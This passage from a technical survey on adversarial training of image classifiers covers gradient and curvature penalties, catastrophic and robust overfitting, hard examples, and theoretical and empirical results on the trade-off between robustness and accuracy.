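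A small gradient alone proves nothing. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, use a loss equal to the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, which is negative when the prediction is right. Let m be the margin by which the correct class leads, and let ω(ε) be the most by which the loss can exceed its linear estimate within distance ε of any input. No change of size less than ε can cause an error if

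$$\frac{m-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla_x L\|_*} \ge \varepsilon$$

If the margin is 0.6, ω(0.2) is 0.1 and the dual norm of the gradient is 2, the left side is 0.25, so the prediction is safe at a radius of 0.2. Dividing all the scores by ten divides the margin, ω and the gradient by ten, so the left side is still 0.25. In practice ω has to be estimated, so the bound is a heuristic for real networks.

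### Random noise

Noise in the inputs also leads to a gradient penalty, but a weaker one. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, restate a 1995 theorem by Christopher Bishop. For squared loss and Gaussian noise of variance σ², training on noisy inputs is equivalent, up to higher-order terms, to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2\big]$$

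The first-order effect of the noise disappears because a random change is as likely to raise the prediction as to lower it. A second-order term also involves the curvature of f, but it is multiplied by the error, so it averages to zero when f is close to the mean response.

An opponent always picks the harmful direction, so the first-order effect remains. For a nearly linear f with error e, the worst case adds the same two terms as in linear regression:

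$$2\varepsilon|e|\,\|\nabla f\|_* + \varepsilon^2\|\nabla f\|_*^2$$

With one covariate, a slope of 1, an error of 1 and ε = σ = 0.1, the worst case adds 0.21 and the noise adds 0.01. If ε and σ are both 0.01, the worst case adds 0.0201 and the noise adds 0.0001. At an example that the model fits exactly, the term linear in ε vanishes and the two penalties are equal.

This equality holds only when there is one covariate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so Gaussian noise with a typical length of 0.5 has a standard deviation of only 0.009 per number. If the gradient of f has length 1, this noise adds about 0.00008 to the loss, while the worst change of the same length adds 0.25 at an exact fit.

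### Penalties on all the outputs

A classifier has one output per class, and TRADES compares all of them at the original and changed inputs. Helland and VanHoudnos expand this comparison to second order. There is no first-order term, since the difference between the outputs is zero at the original input and cannot be negative. What remains is

$$\frac{\beta\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\big\|F^{1/2}J(x)\big\|^2$$

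where β is the weight on the TRADES penalty. J, the Jacobian, lists how fast each output changes with each covariate, and F rescales the outputs so that a given change counts for more when a probability is small. The norm is an operator norm, the greatest length of output change that an input change of size one can cause. For a single output it is the dual norm of the gradient.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proved an exact version of this link for ReLU networks. They measured the loss by a norm of the change in the scores and assumed a neighbourhood small enough that the network is linear inside it. The largest such change is then ε times the operator norm of the Jacobian at that input. This penalty depends on the data, unlike a penalty on the network's weight matrices.

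### Measured flatness

Adversarial training can make the loss much flatter, even at images the network did not see in training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured the loss gradient at 10,000 ImageNet validation images. For Swin-B, a transformer that processes an image in patches, the average ℓ1 norm was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. For ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, the averages were 3,013 and 57.

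Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, then trained it further on adversarial examples. They measured curvature by computing all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian at 100 random test images, and found that the extra training greatly reduced the largest ones. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so the second derivatives of its scores are zero almost everywhere. They therefore compared gradients at points a short but finite distance apart, which captures how the slope changes from one piece to the next.

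Their attack results also suggest that the loss became more linear. At a radius of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% against FGSM, which takes one step, and 0.2% against 20-step PGD. After the extra training, the accuracies were 61.0% and 56.9%. One step was now almost as effective as twenty, as one would expect if the gradient at the original image pointed towards nearly the worst input.

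Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained networks at a range of ℓ2 radii on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three random seeds at each radius. The average largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, fell steeply at small radii and then levelled off, with very similar results across seeds.

These measurements are strong evidence that adversarial training flattens the loss, including at new images. They do not show whether the flatness causes the robustness or only accompanies it.

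### Penalties in place of adversarial training

One way to find out is to impose flatness directly and measure the resulting robustness. Finlay and Oberman penalised the squared norm of the loss gradient. This form arises when the adversary's objective includes a penalty on the squared distance moved, as in Sinha and colleagues' method, and the curvature is not too large. Finlay and Oberman estimated the gradient norm from the difference in loss between two nearby points, which cut training time to less than half that of seven-step adversarial training.

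Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature, measured by the change in the gradient along the FGSM direction. They applied the penalty to already trained networks for 20 passes through the data. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, searched each neighbourhood for the point where the loss departs most from its linear estimate, then penalised that departure and the change predicted by the gradient. Their method still needs an inner search, but a shorter one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the first-order penalty almost unchanged, with 1.5 times the weight that the expansion gives.

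The table compares each penalty with adversarial training. The radius is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The attacks differ between papers, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Penalty and network | Standard accuracy, penalty | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, penalty | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and Oberman: squared gradient, CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 83.7% | 41.3% | 54.0% |
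| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues: curvature, CIFAR-10, small network | 81.2% | 79.4% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues: curvature, CIFAR-10, wide network | 83.1% | 87.3% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| Qin and colleagues: departure from linearity, CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 85.3% | 52.8% | 49.8% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues: gradient, ImageNet, Swin-B | 77.8% | 77.2% | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues: gradient, ImageNet, ResNet-50 with GELU | 60.3% | 59.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |
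| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues: gradient, ImageNet, ResNet-50 with ReLU | 16.9% | 59.5% | 6.8% | 31.6% |

Apart from the last row, the gradient and curvature penalties achieved three quarters to nine tenths of adversarial training's robust accuracy. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took their comparison figures from Mądry and colleagues' paper, so the networks in those rows were not identical. They also ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the penalty only hides the gradient from attackers. An attack that uses no gradients was weaker than PGD, leaving their wide network with 44.5% accuracy.

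The linearity penalty of Qin and colleagues did better than adversarial training only under a strong attack. On a slightly smaller network, it scored 51.1% against the strongest attack, compared with 48.8% for adversarial training. Against a weak attack, it scored 54.2%, compared with 56.8% for adversarial training.

The networks in the last two rows differ only in their activation function. GELU is a smooth curve close to ReLU. With ReLU, the input gradient jumps as the input crosses from one linear piece to another, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that gradient descent on the penalty is then not guaranteed to work. They think this explains many earlier disappointing results. The penalty can still work with ReLU, however, as it did in Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks. Their version compares the loss at inputs a finite distance apart, so it also discourages some increases in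 loss just beyond the current linear piece, which may have helped.

The remaining gap grows with the radius, as expected of a first-order approximation. For Swin-B it was 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255, so training it at a smaller radius might have widened the gap at that smaller radius.

Flatness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each image, without penalising the gradients' size. It reached 35.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, more than half the figure for adversarial training, whereas an ordinary network scores 0%. Robustness therefore seems to depend on the direction of the gradients as well as their size.

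A network can become too flat to be useful. Helland and VanHoudnos trained a CIFAR-10 network with a TRADES weight of 10,000 instead of the usual 6, and it classified every image as a ship. No attack can change its predictions, but it is right on only one image in ten.

### When one-step training collapses

One-step training relies on the linear approximation, under which a single FGSM step should find nearly the worst input. Training can make this approximation fail. The network's accuracy on FGSM examples then stays high or rises while its accuracy against PGD falls to almost zero, often within a short stretch of training. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and it happened to Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network.

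The outer step lowers the loss only at the end of the FGSM step, so the network can learn to make the loss curved along the step instead of flat. Suppose that the loss a fraction t of the way along the step is 0.1 + 12t(1 − t). It is 0.1 at both the training input and the end of the step, so training appears to have succeeded, but it is 3.1 halfway along. Extrapolating linearly from the slope at the start gives a loss of 12.1 at the end, which is too high by 12.

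Qin and colleagues measured errors of this kind on CIFAR-10. Throughout training, they searched each training image's neighbourhood for the point where the loss was farthest from its linear estimate. The gap was of the order of 10 with one or two inner steps and 0.1 with four or more. A few extra steps are enough because they can reach the high loss in the middle, which the outer step then has to lower.

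Using more inner steps is the simplest remedy, but it makes training slower again. Wong, Rice and Kolter kept the single step but started it from a random point in the neighbourhood, so that the network could not fit one fixed end point. They also tested the network against PGD during training and stopped if its accuracy collapsed. With these changes, an FGSM-trained network performed almost as well as a PGD-trained one in a comparison on CIFAR-10 by Helland and VanHoudnos, which used 15 epochs (passes through the training data).

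Other remedies preserve the linearity directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalised differences in direction between the gradient at the training input and the gradient at a random nearby point. The linearity penalty of Qin and colleagues has a similar purpose, and made training on ImageNet five times faster than multi-step adversarial training. The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalises changes in the gradient along the direction FGSM uses.

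### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training avoids this collapse, but the flatness it produces at training inputs may not carry over to new ones. The evidence from the ImageNet gradients is mixed. For the adversarially trained Swin-B network, the average gradient norm was 11 at validation images where a ten-step attack failed and 76 where it succeeded. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that the gradients were mostly large at images the network misclassified even without an attack.

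Part of this difference comes from the loss. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy is 1 − p times the gradient of the score, so a score of the same steepness gives a loss gradient 90 times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.99. The larger loss gradients where the network fails therefore do not prove that the scores are steeper there. The hundredfold fall from ordinary to adversarial training is harder to explain this way, because the adversarially trained network misclassifies more unmodified images, which should raise its average gradient.

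Accuracy during training gives clearer evidence. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter tracked networks through long runs of adversarial training. Robust accuracy kept rising on the training set, but on test images it peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate (which sets the size of the parameter updates) and then fell for most of the remaining run. They called this robust overfitting and found it on several image datasets, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Deep networks usually overfit much less in this way under ordinary training.

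Their remedy was early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Plain PGD training with early stopping matched the reported gains of almost all newer methods at the time, including TRADES. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had therefore come from stopping training at a better time.

Classical regularisation did not solve the problem, but later work has reduced it. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely mitigate it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, describe several other methods. Some average the network's parameters over training. Others replace the fixed label with another network's predictions or a running average of the network's own earlier predictions. Replacing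 the label weakens the requirement that the network predict the one observed response with full confidence throughout the neighbourhood.

### Hard examples

Lee and colleagues trace much of the overfitting to examples that are hard for the network to learn. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, and compared the hardest 10,000 with the easiest 10,000. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy in PGD training began to rise on the hard images and, at the same time, to fall rapidly on test images. Accuracy on the easy images did not change. In ordinary training, test accuracy fell only slightly after the same drop in learning rate.

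They repeated the experiment at several radii. At larger radii, accuracy on the hard images rose more after the drop, and test accuracy fell more. When they removed hard images from training after epoch 100, test accuracy improved under both kinds of training, but more under PGD. This makes it unlikely that the two changes at epoch 100 coincided by chance.

A one-dimensional example suggests why memorising a bad label does more harm in robust training than in ordinary training. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and every input belongs to class 0, but the input at 2 is mislabelled as class 1. Ordinary training can fit the mistake with an arbitrarily narrow spike at 2. Robust training with a radius of 0.3 can fit it only by keeping the function flat around 2, which spreads the error to every input from 1.7 to 2.3. If new inputs are uniform between 0 and 4, the classifier gets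 at least 15% of them wrong. An opponent with the same radius can also move inputs between 1.4 and 1.7 and between 2.3 and 2.6 into the misclassified region, so the robust error is at least 30%.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, for a linear classifier, an attack increases the difficulty of hard examples more than that of easy ones. They measure an example's difficulty by the size of its parameter gradient, which depends on 1 − p. If an attack lowers each score by 0.4, 1 − p rises from 0.38 to 0.48 for a hard example with a score of 0.5, but only from 0.018 to 0.027 for an easy one with a score of 4. Hard examples therefore have even more influence on each update after an attack.

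Removing all the hard examples is not ideal, because some are useful and it is difficult to decide which to remove. Lee and colleagues instead soften each label in proportion to the example's difficulty. An easy dog image might keep a target probability of nearly 1 for "dog", while a hard one might get 0.8, with the rest shared among the other classes. They report that this improves robustness across various datasets and training algorithms.

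### When overfitting does no harm

A network sometimes fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new inputs, which theorists call benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proved that this can happen under adversarial training in a simplified vision transformer. The network has one attention layer, which decides how much weight to give each patch of an image, followed by a fixed linear layer.

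In their model of the data, one patch contains a signal that identifies the class, and the others contain only random noise. Let S be the length of the signal vector and τ the distance by which the opponent may move each patch. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and τ is not too large, training brings the robust training loss close to zero, and the errors on new images satisfy

$$\text{standard error} \le e^{-K}, \qquad \text{robust error} \le e^{-K(1-\tau/S)^2}$$

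where K grows with the number of covariates and with the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. If K is 10, the bound on the standard error is 0.005%. An opponent with τ equal to half of S raises the bound on the robust error to 8%.

The radius τ also changes what the network learns. When τ is small, training proceeds much as it would without an opponent, and the attention layer learns to pick out the signal. When τ is larger but still below roughly S, the opponent's changes cancel the updates to the attention layer. The layer continues to weight all patches almost equally, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. The network can still generalise but needs a stronger signal or more data. When τ is larger still, the error on new images becomes substantial.

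The theorem does not contradict the findings on hard examples, because its assumptions exclude such examples. It assumes that every image has a correct label and a signal of the same strength. It also requires the number of covariates in each patch to exceed the square of the number of training images, up to other factors. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this requirement, with 50,000 training images and only 3,072 covariates in a whole image. Zhang, Ding and colleagues also cite work by Hao and Zhang on noisy data, in which linear and kernel-type regression models that overfit have larger Lipschitz constants and a higher risk under attack.

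## Whether robust training must cost accuracy

Robustly trained networks usually make more mistakes on unmodified images than ordinary networks. PGD training lowered the standard accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wider CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues argued that some of this loss may be unavoidable because a robust model cannot rely on useful patterns that a small change to the input can reverse. Other researchers attribute the loss to the amount of data, the choice of model or the training method.

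### One reliable covariate and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues argued from a simple model of the data in which the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first covariate equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d further covariates is normal with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the first covariate alone gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak covariate is right only 51.6% of the time. But the average of the weak covariates has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.997% of the time.

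Suppose an opponent can move every covariate by up to 2η, or 0.08. Subtracting 0.08y from each weak covariate changes its mean from 0.04y to −0.04y. The weak covariates then have the same distribution as if the label were −y, so predictions based on their average are wrong 99.997% of the time. The first covariate remains useful, because a change of 0.08 cannot turn 1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict affects every classifier. If the standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the ℓ∞ radius is at least 2η, then

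$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The proof counts errors in two situations. Let u be the classifier's error rate when the first covariate agrees with the label, and v its error rate when the first covariate has the wrong sign. The standard error is then pu + (1 − p)v. The attack makes the weak covariates point to −y. If the first covariate is right, the classifier sees the same kind of disagreement as before with the labels swapped, so it now answers correctly only as often as it used to err, which is v. If the first covariate is wrong as well, all the evidence points to −y, and the classifier is correct with probability u. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

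$$p\,v + (1-p)\,u$$

A classifier allowed a standard error of 1% does best under attack if it makes all its errors when the covariates disagree. They disagree in 5% of cases, so it can err in a fifth of those. Then u = 0 and v = 0.2, and its accuracy under attack is 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

More data cannot raise this limit, because the proof does not depend on how the classifier was obtained. A classifier that uses only the first covariate scores 95% with or without the attack.

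### Why ordinary training is not enough

A second theorem compares ordinary and robust training on the same data, for linear classifiers trained on the full distribution with the hinge loss and a penalty on the squared weights. If η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives a standard accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1% at a radius of 2η. Robust training gives a classifier whose standard accuracy is p and whose robust accuracy is also p at any radius below 1.

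The difference arises because an ℓ∞ opponent can lower a linear classifier's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, each unit of weight lets the opponent subtract 0.08 from the margin. A unit adds 0.9 to the average margin when placed on the first covariate but only 0.04 when placed on a weak one, so robust training gives the weak covariates no weight.

Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in a linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 5 and 7. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the digit, while robust training gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold that depended on the radius. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier that was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training is therefore not the only way to remove weak covariates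 when they are easy to identify.

### Experiments on images

In a deep network on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell steadily as the ℓ∞ training radius grew:

| Training radius | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

The ordinary network had robust accuracy below 1% at all three non-zero radii. Tsipras and colleagues also tried batches that were half unmodified and half adversarial. At radius 8/255, this raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

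The effect on standard accuracy also depended on the size of the training set. With few examples, robust training improved accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The advantage shrank as the researchers added examples, and with enough data robust networks became less accurate than ordinary ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. Tsipras and colleagues explain the early benefit as data augmentation, since robust training adds altered copies of scarce examples. Their model of the data suggests that the later loss occurs because an ordinary network can learn from many examples whether each weak covariate correlates positively or negatively with the label, while a robust network cannot use this information.

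Robust networks also seemed to rely on features that people can recognise. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel as an image. It looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible features for robust ones. When they ran PGD with a much larger radius than in training, the altered images for robust networks often looked like members of another class, while those for ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the original.

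They described this work as exploratory, and it does not show that robust networks categorise images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and 17 other robust models, rejects that claim in its title.

### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* extends the argument from single covariates to features, which are any functions of the input. Each feature f is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

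$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

In the example above, the attack reduces the first covariate's correlation with the label from 0.90 to 0.82. The rescaled average of the weak covariates is a useful, non-robust feature, because its correlation starts higher, at 0.97, but falls to −0.97 under attack.

The paper tests whether real images contain such features by changing the training data. In one experiment, the researchers gave each CIFAR-10 training image a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network assign it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images still did well on unmodified test images with their correct labels. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that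 predict the real classes.

Another experiment involved building images that kept only the features a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness. Training on images built with an ordinary network instead produced a network that was accurate but had almost no robustness.

These experiments are good evidence that networks use predictive patterns that people do not see. They do not show whether the remaining, robust patterns would be enough for high accuracy. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the robust patterns are not enough, because the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time.

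### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real image classes are too far apart for such a conflict. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. These are the smallest distances they found, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual radius |
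|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

They excluded a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance in the table is at least three times the radius, so the neighbourhoods of the remaining images with different labels do not overlap.

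Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust if the classes themselves are at least 2r apart. For two classes that occupy the regions X₊ and X₋, one such classifier is the sign of

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, X_-) - \mathrm{dist}(x, X_+)}{2r}$$

On X₊ the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. On X₋ it is at most −1. Moving an input by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so f changes by less than 1 and keeps its sign. The slope of f is at most 1/r. A separation of 0.212 would give r = 0.106, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 radius.

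From this they concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. The theorem is sound, but it applies to the regions that the classes occupy, and Yang and colleagues could measure only samples. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' model would pass the same test, because examples with thousands of covariates tend to be far apart whatever their labels are. Among 50,000 examples drawn with d = 10,000, every two would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some covariate, while 2ε is only 0.16. Some function would therefore fit the whole sample robustly, yet no classifier could be both highly accurate and robust on new examples.

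Robust training did not reduce the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' larger network on MNIST, an easy dataset. At a radius of 0.1, the network scored 99.51% on unmodified digits and 86.01% under ten-step PGD after ordinary training. With TRADES, it scored 99.59% and 98.73%.

### Classifiers that are too simple

Robust training may also lose accuracy because of the set of classifiers it can choose from. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which each of n covariates equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. With 40,000 covariates, their sum has mean 800y and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is right 99.997% of the time. An opponent who can move each covariate by 0.5 can move the sum by 20,000, enough to reverse its sign.

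No linear classifier solves the problem. One that uses a single covariate is safe, because a change of 0.5 cannot reverse its sign, but it is right only 51% of the time. Using more covariates improves standard accuracy and makes the attack more effective. For classifiers that add up any chosen set of covariates, Nakkiran proved that

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

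for some positive constant γ. A very low standard error therefore forces the robust error close to 1.

A slightly more complex classifier avoids the conflict by rounding each covariate to 1 or −1 before adding them up. Rounding undoes every change smaller than 1, so standard and robust accuracy are both 99.997%. Rounding would not help in Tsipras and colleagues' model, where a weak covariate can take any value and, after the attack, looks just like one from the other class.

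Nakkiran's example also shows that a robust and accurate classifier can exist without the separation that Yang and colleagues require. The classes are not separated because every combination of 1s and −1s can occur with either label, although most combinations are far more likely with one label than the other.

Rounding takes little computation, but robustness can require a much more complex classifier. In another of Nakkiran's examples, the label is a function of a string of bits that no feasible program can compute much better than by guessing. The input contains the bits and one extra covariate that reveals the label through a difference of size ε. An ordinary classifier can use the extra covariate and always be right. An opponent can erase that difference, so a robust classifier has to compute the hard function.

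Nobody knows whether image classification resembles either example. Mądry and colleagues found that widening their CIFAR-10 network improved both standard and robust accuracy, which fits the view that small networks are part of the reason robust training lowers accuracy.

### Too few examples

Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that robust accuracy can require far more data than standard accuracy. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2018 setting, in which two equally common classes follow normal distributions with opposite means. A single example can be enough to train a classifier with high standard accuracy, but that classifier has low robust accuracy.

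Suppose there are 10,000 covariates, each with mean y and a standard deviation of 5, and the radius is 0.5. A linear classifier whose weights are one training example multiplied by its label has standard accuracy above 99.9% but robust accuracy close to zero. Averaging ten such examples raises robust accuracy above 99%. The weights from one example contain large random errors, which mostly cancel when the classifier computes the weighted sum of an unmodified input. An opponent can exploit all of them at once, because each error adds to the sum of the absolute weights.

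Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off does not arise here, because unlimited data would give a classifier both robust and accurate. Raghunathan and colleagues made a related point in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* with a synthetic problem in which adversarial training overfits.

Real networks are much more accurate on training images than on test images. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 99.84% on unmodified training images and about 93% on the same images under attack. On test images it scored 83.51% unmodified and 43.51% under attack. Accuracy and robustness hardly conflicted on the training set, so much of the lost accuracy came from poor generalisation, of which robust overfitting is one form.

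Yang and colleagues reduced the gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With a TRADES weight of 6, dropout raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.58% to 52.32% and left standard accuracy almost unchanged. With plain adversarial training, it raised standard accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy. The standard accuracy of all these networks remained more than seven points below the 93.81% reached by ordinary training.

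Tsipras and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy from robust training appeared as the training set grew. If a shortage of data caused the whole loss, more data should reduce it. The two can be reconciled if ordinary training learns the weak patterns from fewer examples than robust training needs to learn the reliable ones. The accuracy gap between the two methods would then open as data are added and close again only with much larger training sets.

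### How far the boundary moves

Dobriban and colleagues worked out the best possible classifiers for two normally distributed classes, with no limit on data, computing power or the form of the classifier. Under ℓ2 attacks, the Bayes classifier also has the lowest robust error if the classes are equally common. If one class is more common, no classifier has both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error.

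Suppose a single covariate has mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and 90% of examples belong to the class with mean 1. The Bayes classifier predicts that class for inputs above −1.10. At a radius of 0.5, the best robust classifier has its cut-off at −2.20. At the Bayes cut-off, the strip on the common class's side contains more correctly classified examples than the strip on the other side, so the boundary penalty pushes the cut-off away from the common class. This raises robust accuracy from 87.8% to 90.1% and lowers standard accuracy from 93.0% to 91.1%.

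A trade-off of this kind can be very small. At a radius of 0.1, the best robust classifier loses only 0.05 points of standard accuracy. In October 2026, Morris and colleagues proved a general bound on how far the boundary moves when classifiers can have any shape. Within any bounded region, the distance between the robust and Bayes classifiers is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ if the Bayes boundary may have corners}, \qquad \varepsilon \;\text{ if it is smooth}$$

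The bound requires the two class densities to be continuous. Near the Bayes boundary, the difference between them must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

The proof compares the robust region with a copy that has a hole in it. Suppose the region for label 1 extends a distance D beyond the Bayes region, to where label 0 is more likely. Cutting out a ball of radius r around the farthest point protects nearby examples of label 0, but may expose examples of label 1 in a ball of radius r + 2ε. The density of label 0 exceeds that of label 1 by an amount roughly proportional to D, and the larger ball's volume is greater by a fraction of about 2εd/r, where d is the number of covariates. If D is much larger than εd/r, the hole lowers the robust risk, so the original region was not optimal.

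If the boundary may have corners, the proof can use only a ball of radius about D/2, which shows that D is at most of order √(εd). The bound becomes order εd if the boundary is smooth, because the proof can then use a ball of fixed radius.

The new bound on the distance is of order √ε, while an earlier one was of order ε^(1/(d+2)). Ignoring constants, with ten covariates the earlier bound guaranteed a distance of at most 0.1 only for radii ε below 10⁻¹², while the new bound guarantees it for radii below 0.01.

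Moving the decision boundary a distance D from the Bayes boundary adds only about a constant times D² to the error, because the two labels are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary. If the boundary is smooth, the accuracy lost within a bounded region is therefore of order ε².

Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets. With ten covariates and a radius of 0.1, and again ignoring constants, it requires about 10¹⁵ examples if the boundary has corners and more than 10²⁰ for the better bound. Images have thousands of covariates, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee for them.

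### Where the claims conflict

Most of these results differ in what they assume:

| Result | Data | Classifiers | Training data | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | One imperfect robust covariate, radius at least 2η | Any | Unlimited | Severe |
| Nakkiran, rounding example | Covariates equal to 1 or −1 | Linear | Unlimited | Severe, but absent for non-linear classifiers |
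| Schmidt and colleagues | Two equally common normal classes | Any | Limited | Disappears with enough data |
| Dobriban and colleagues | Two normal classes of unequal size | Any | Unlimited | Present, but small at small radii |
| Yang and colleagues | Classes at least 2r apart, radius below r | Any | Class regions known | None |
| Morris and colleagues | Continuous densities, small radius | Any | Unlimited or very large | Vanishes as the radius shrinks |

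All these theorems can be true together. Morris and colleagues contrast their work with results for simple classifiers and include Tsipras and colleagues' theorem among these, although it covers every classifier. The important difference is the radius. In the example with η = 0.04, reducing the radius from 0.08 to 0.008 raises the robust accuracy of the average of the weak covariates from almost zero to 99.9%, and the trade-off practically disappears.

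The main disagreement is over whether a classifier of photographs can be both robust and accurate. Nakkiran assumes that it can, because people seem to be both. Tsipras and colleagues had already questioned this argument, noting that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, a classifier as robust as a person might also have to make as many errors as a person. The distances reported by Yang and colleagues cannot settle the question, because samples can be well separated whether or not their distribution allows a classifier that is both robust and accurate.

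### The gap in current models

Robustly trained networks now lose much less accuracy on CIFAR-10 than they did in 2018. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported some of the best results in 2025. The table compares their models and the 2024 ImageNet leader with the best ordinary accuracy Bunzel found for each dataset.

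| Images and attack | Standard accuracy, robust model | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Gap in standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 99.50% | 3.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 97.00% | 86.06% | 99.50% | 2.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% | 96.08% | 13.6 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 12.2 points |

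A gap of 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 still means more than eight times as many errors.

Part of each gap reflects differences in architecture. Where Bunzel found a published ordinary accuracy for exactly the same architecture, robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points, in the order of the table. These averages include older and weaker robust models. Bunzel also gives a larger CIFAR-100 average of 17.5 points, which uses similar architectures as stand-ins. That figure is too high because the baseline for at least one stand-in is its CIFAR-10 accuracy.

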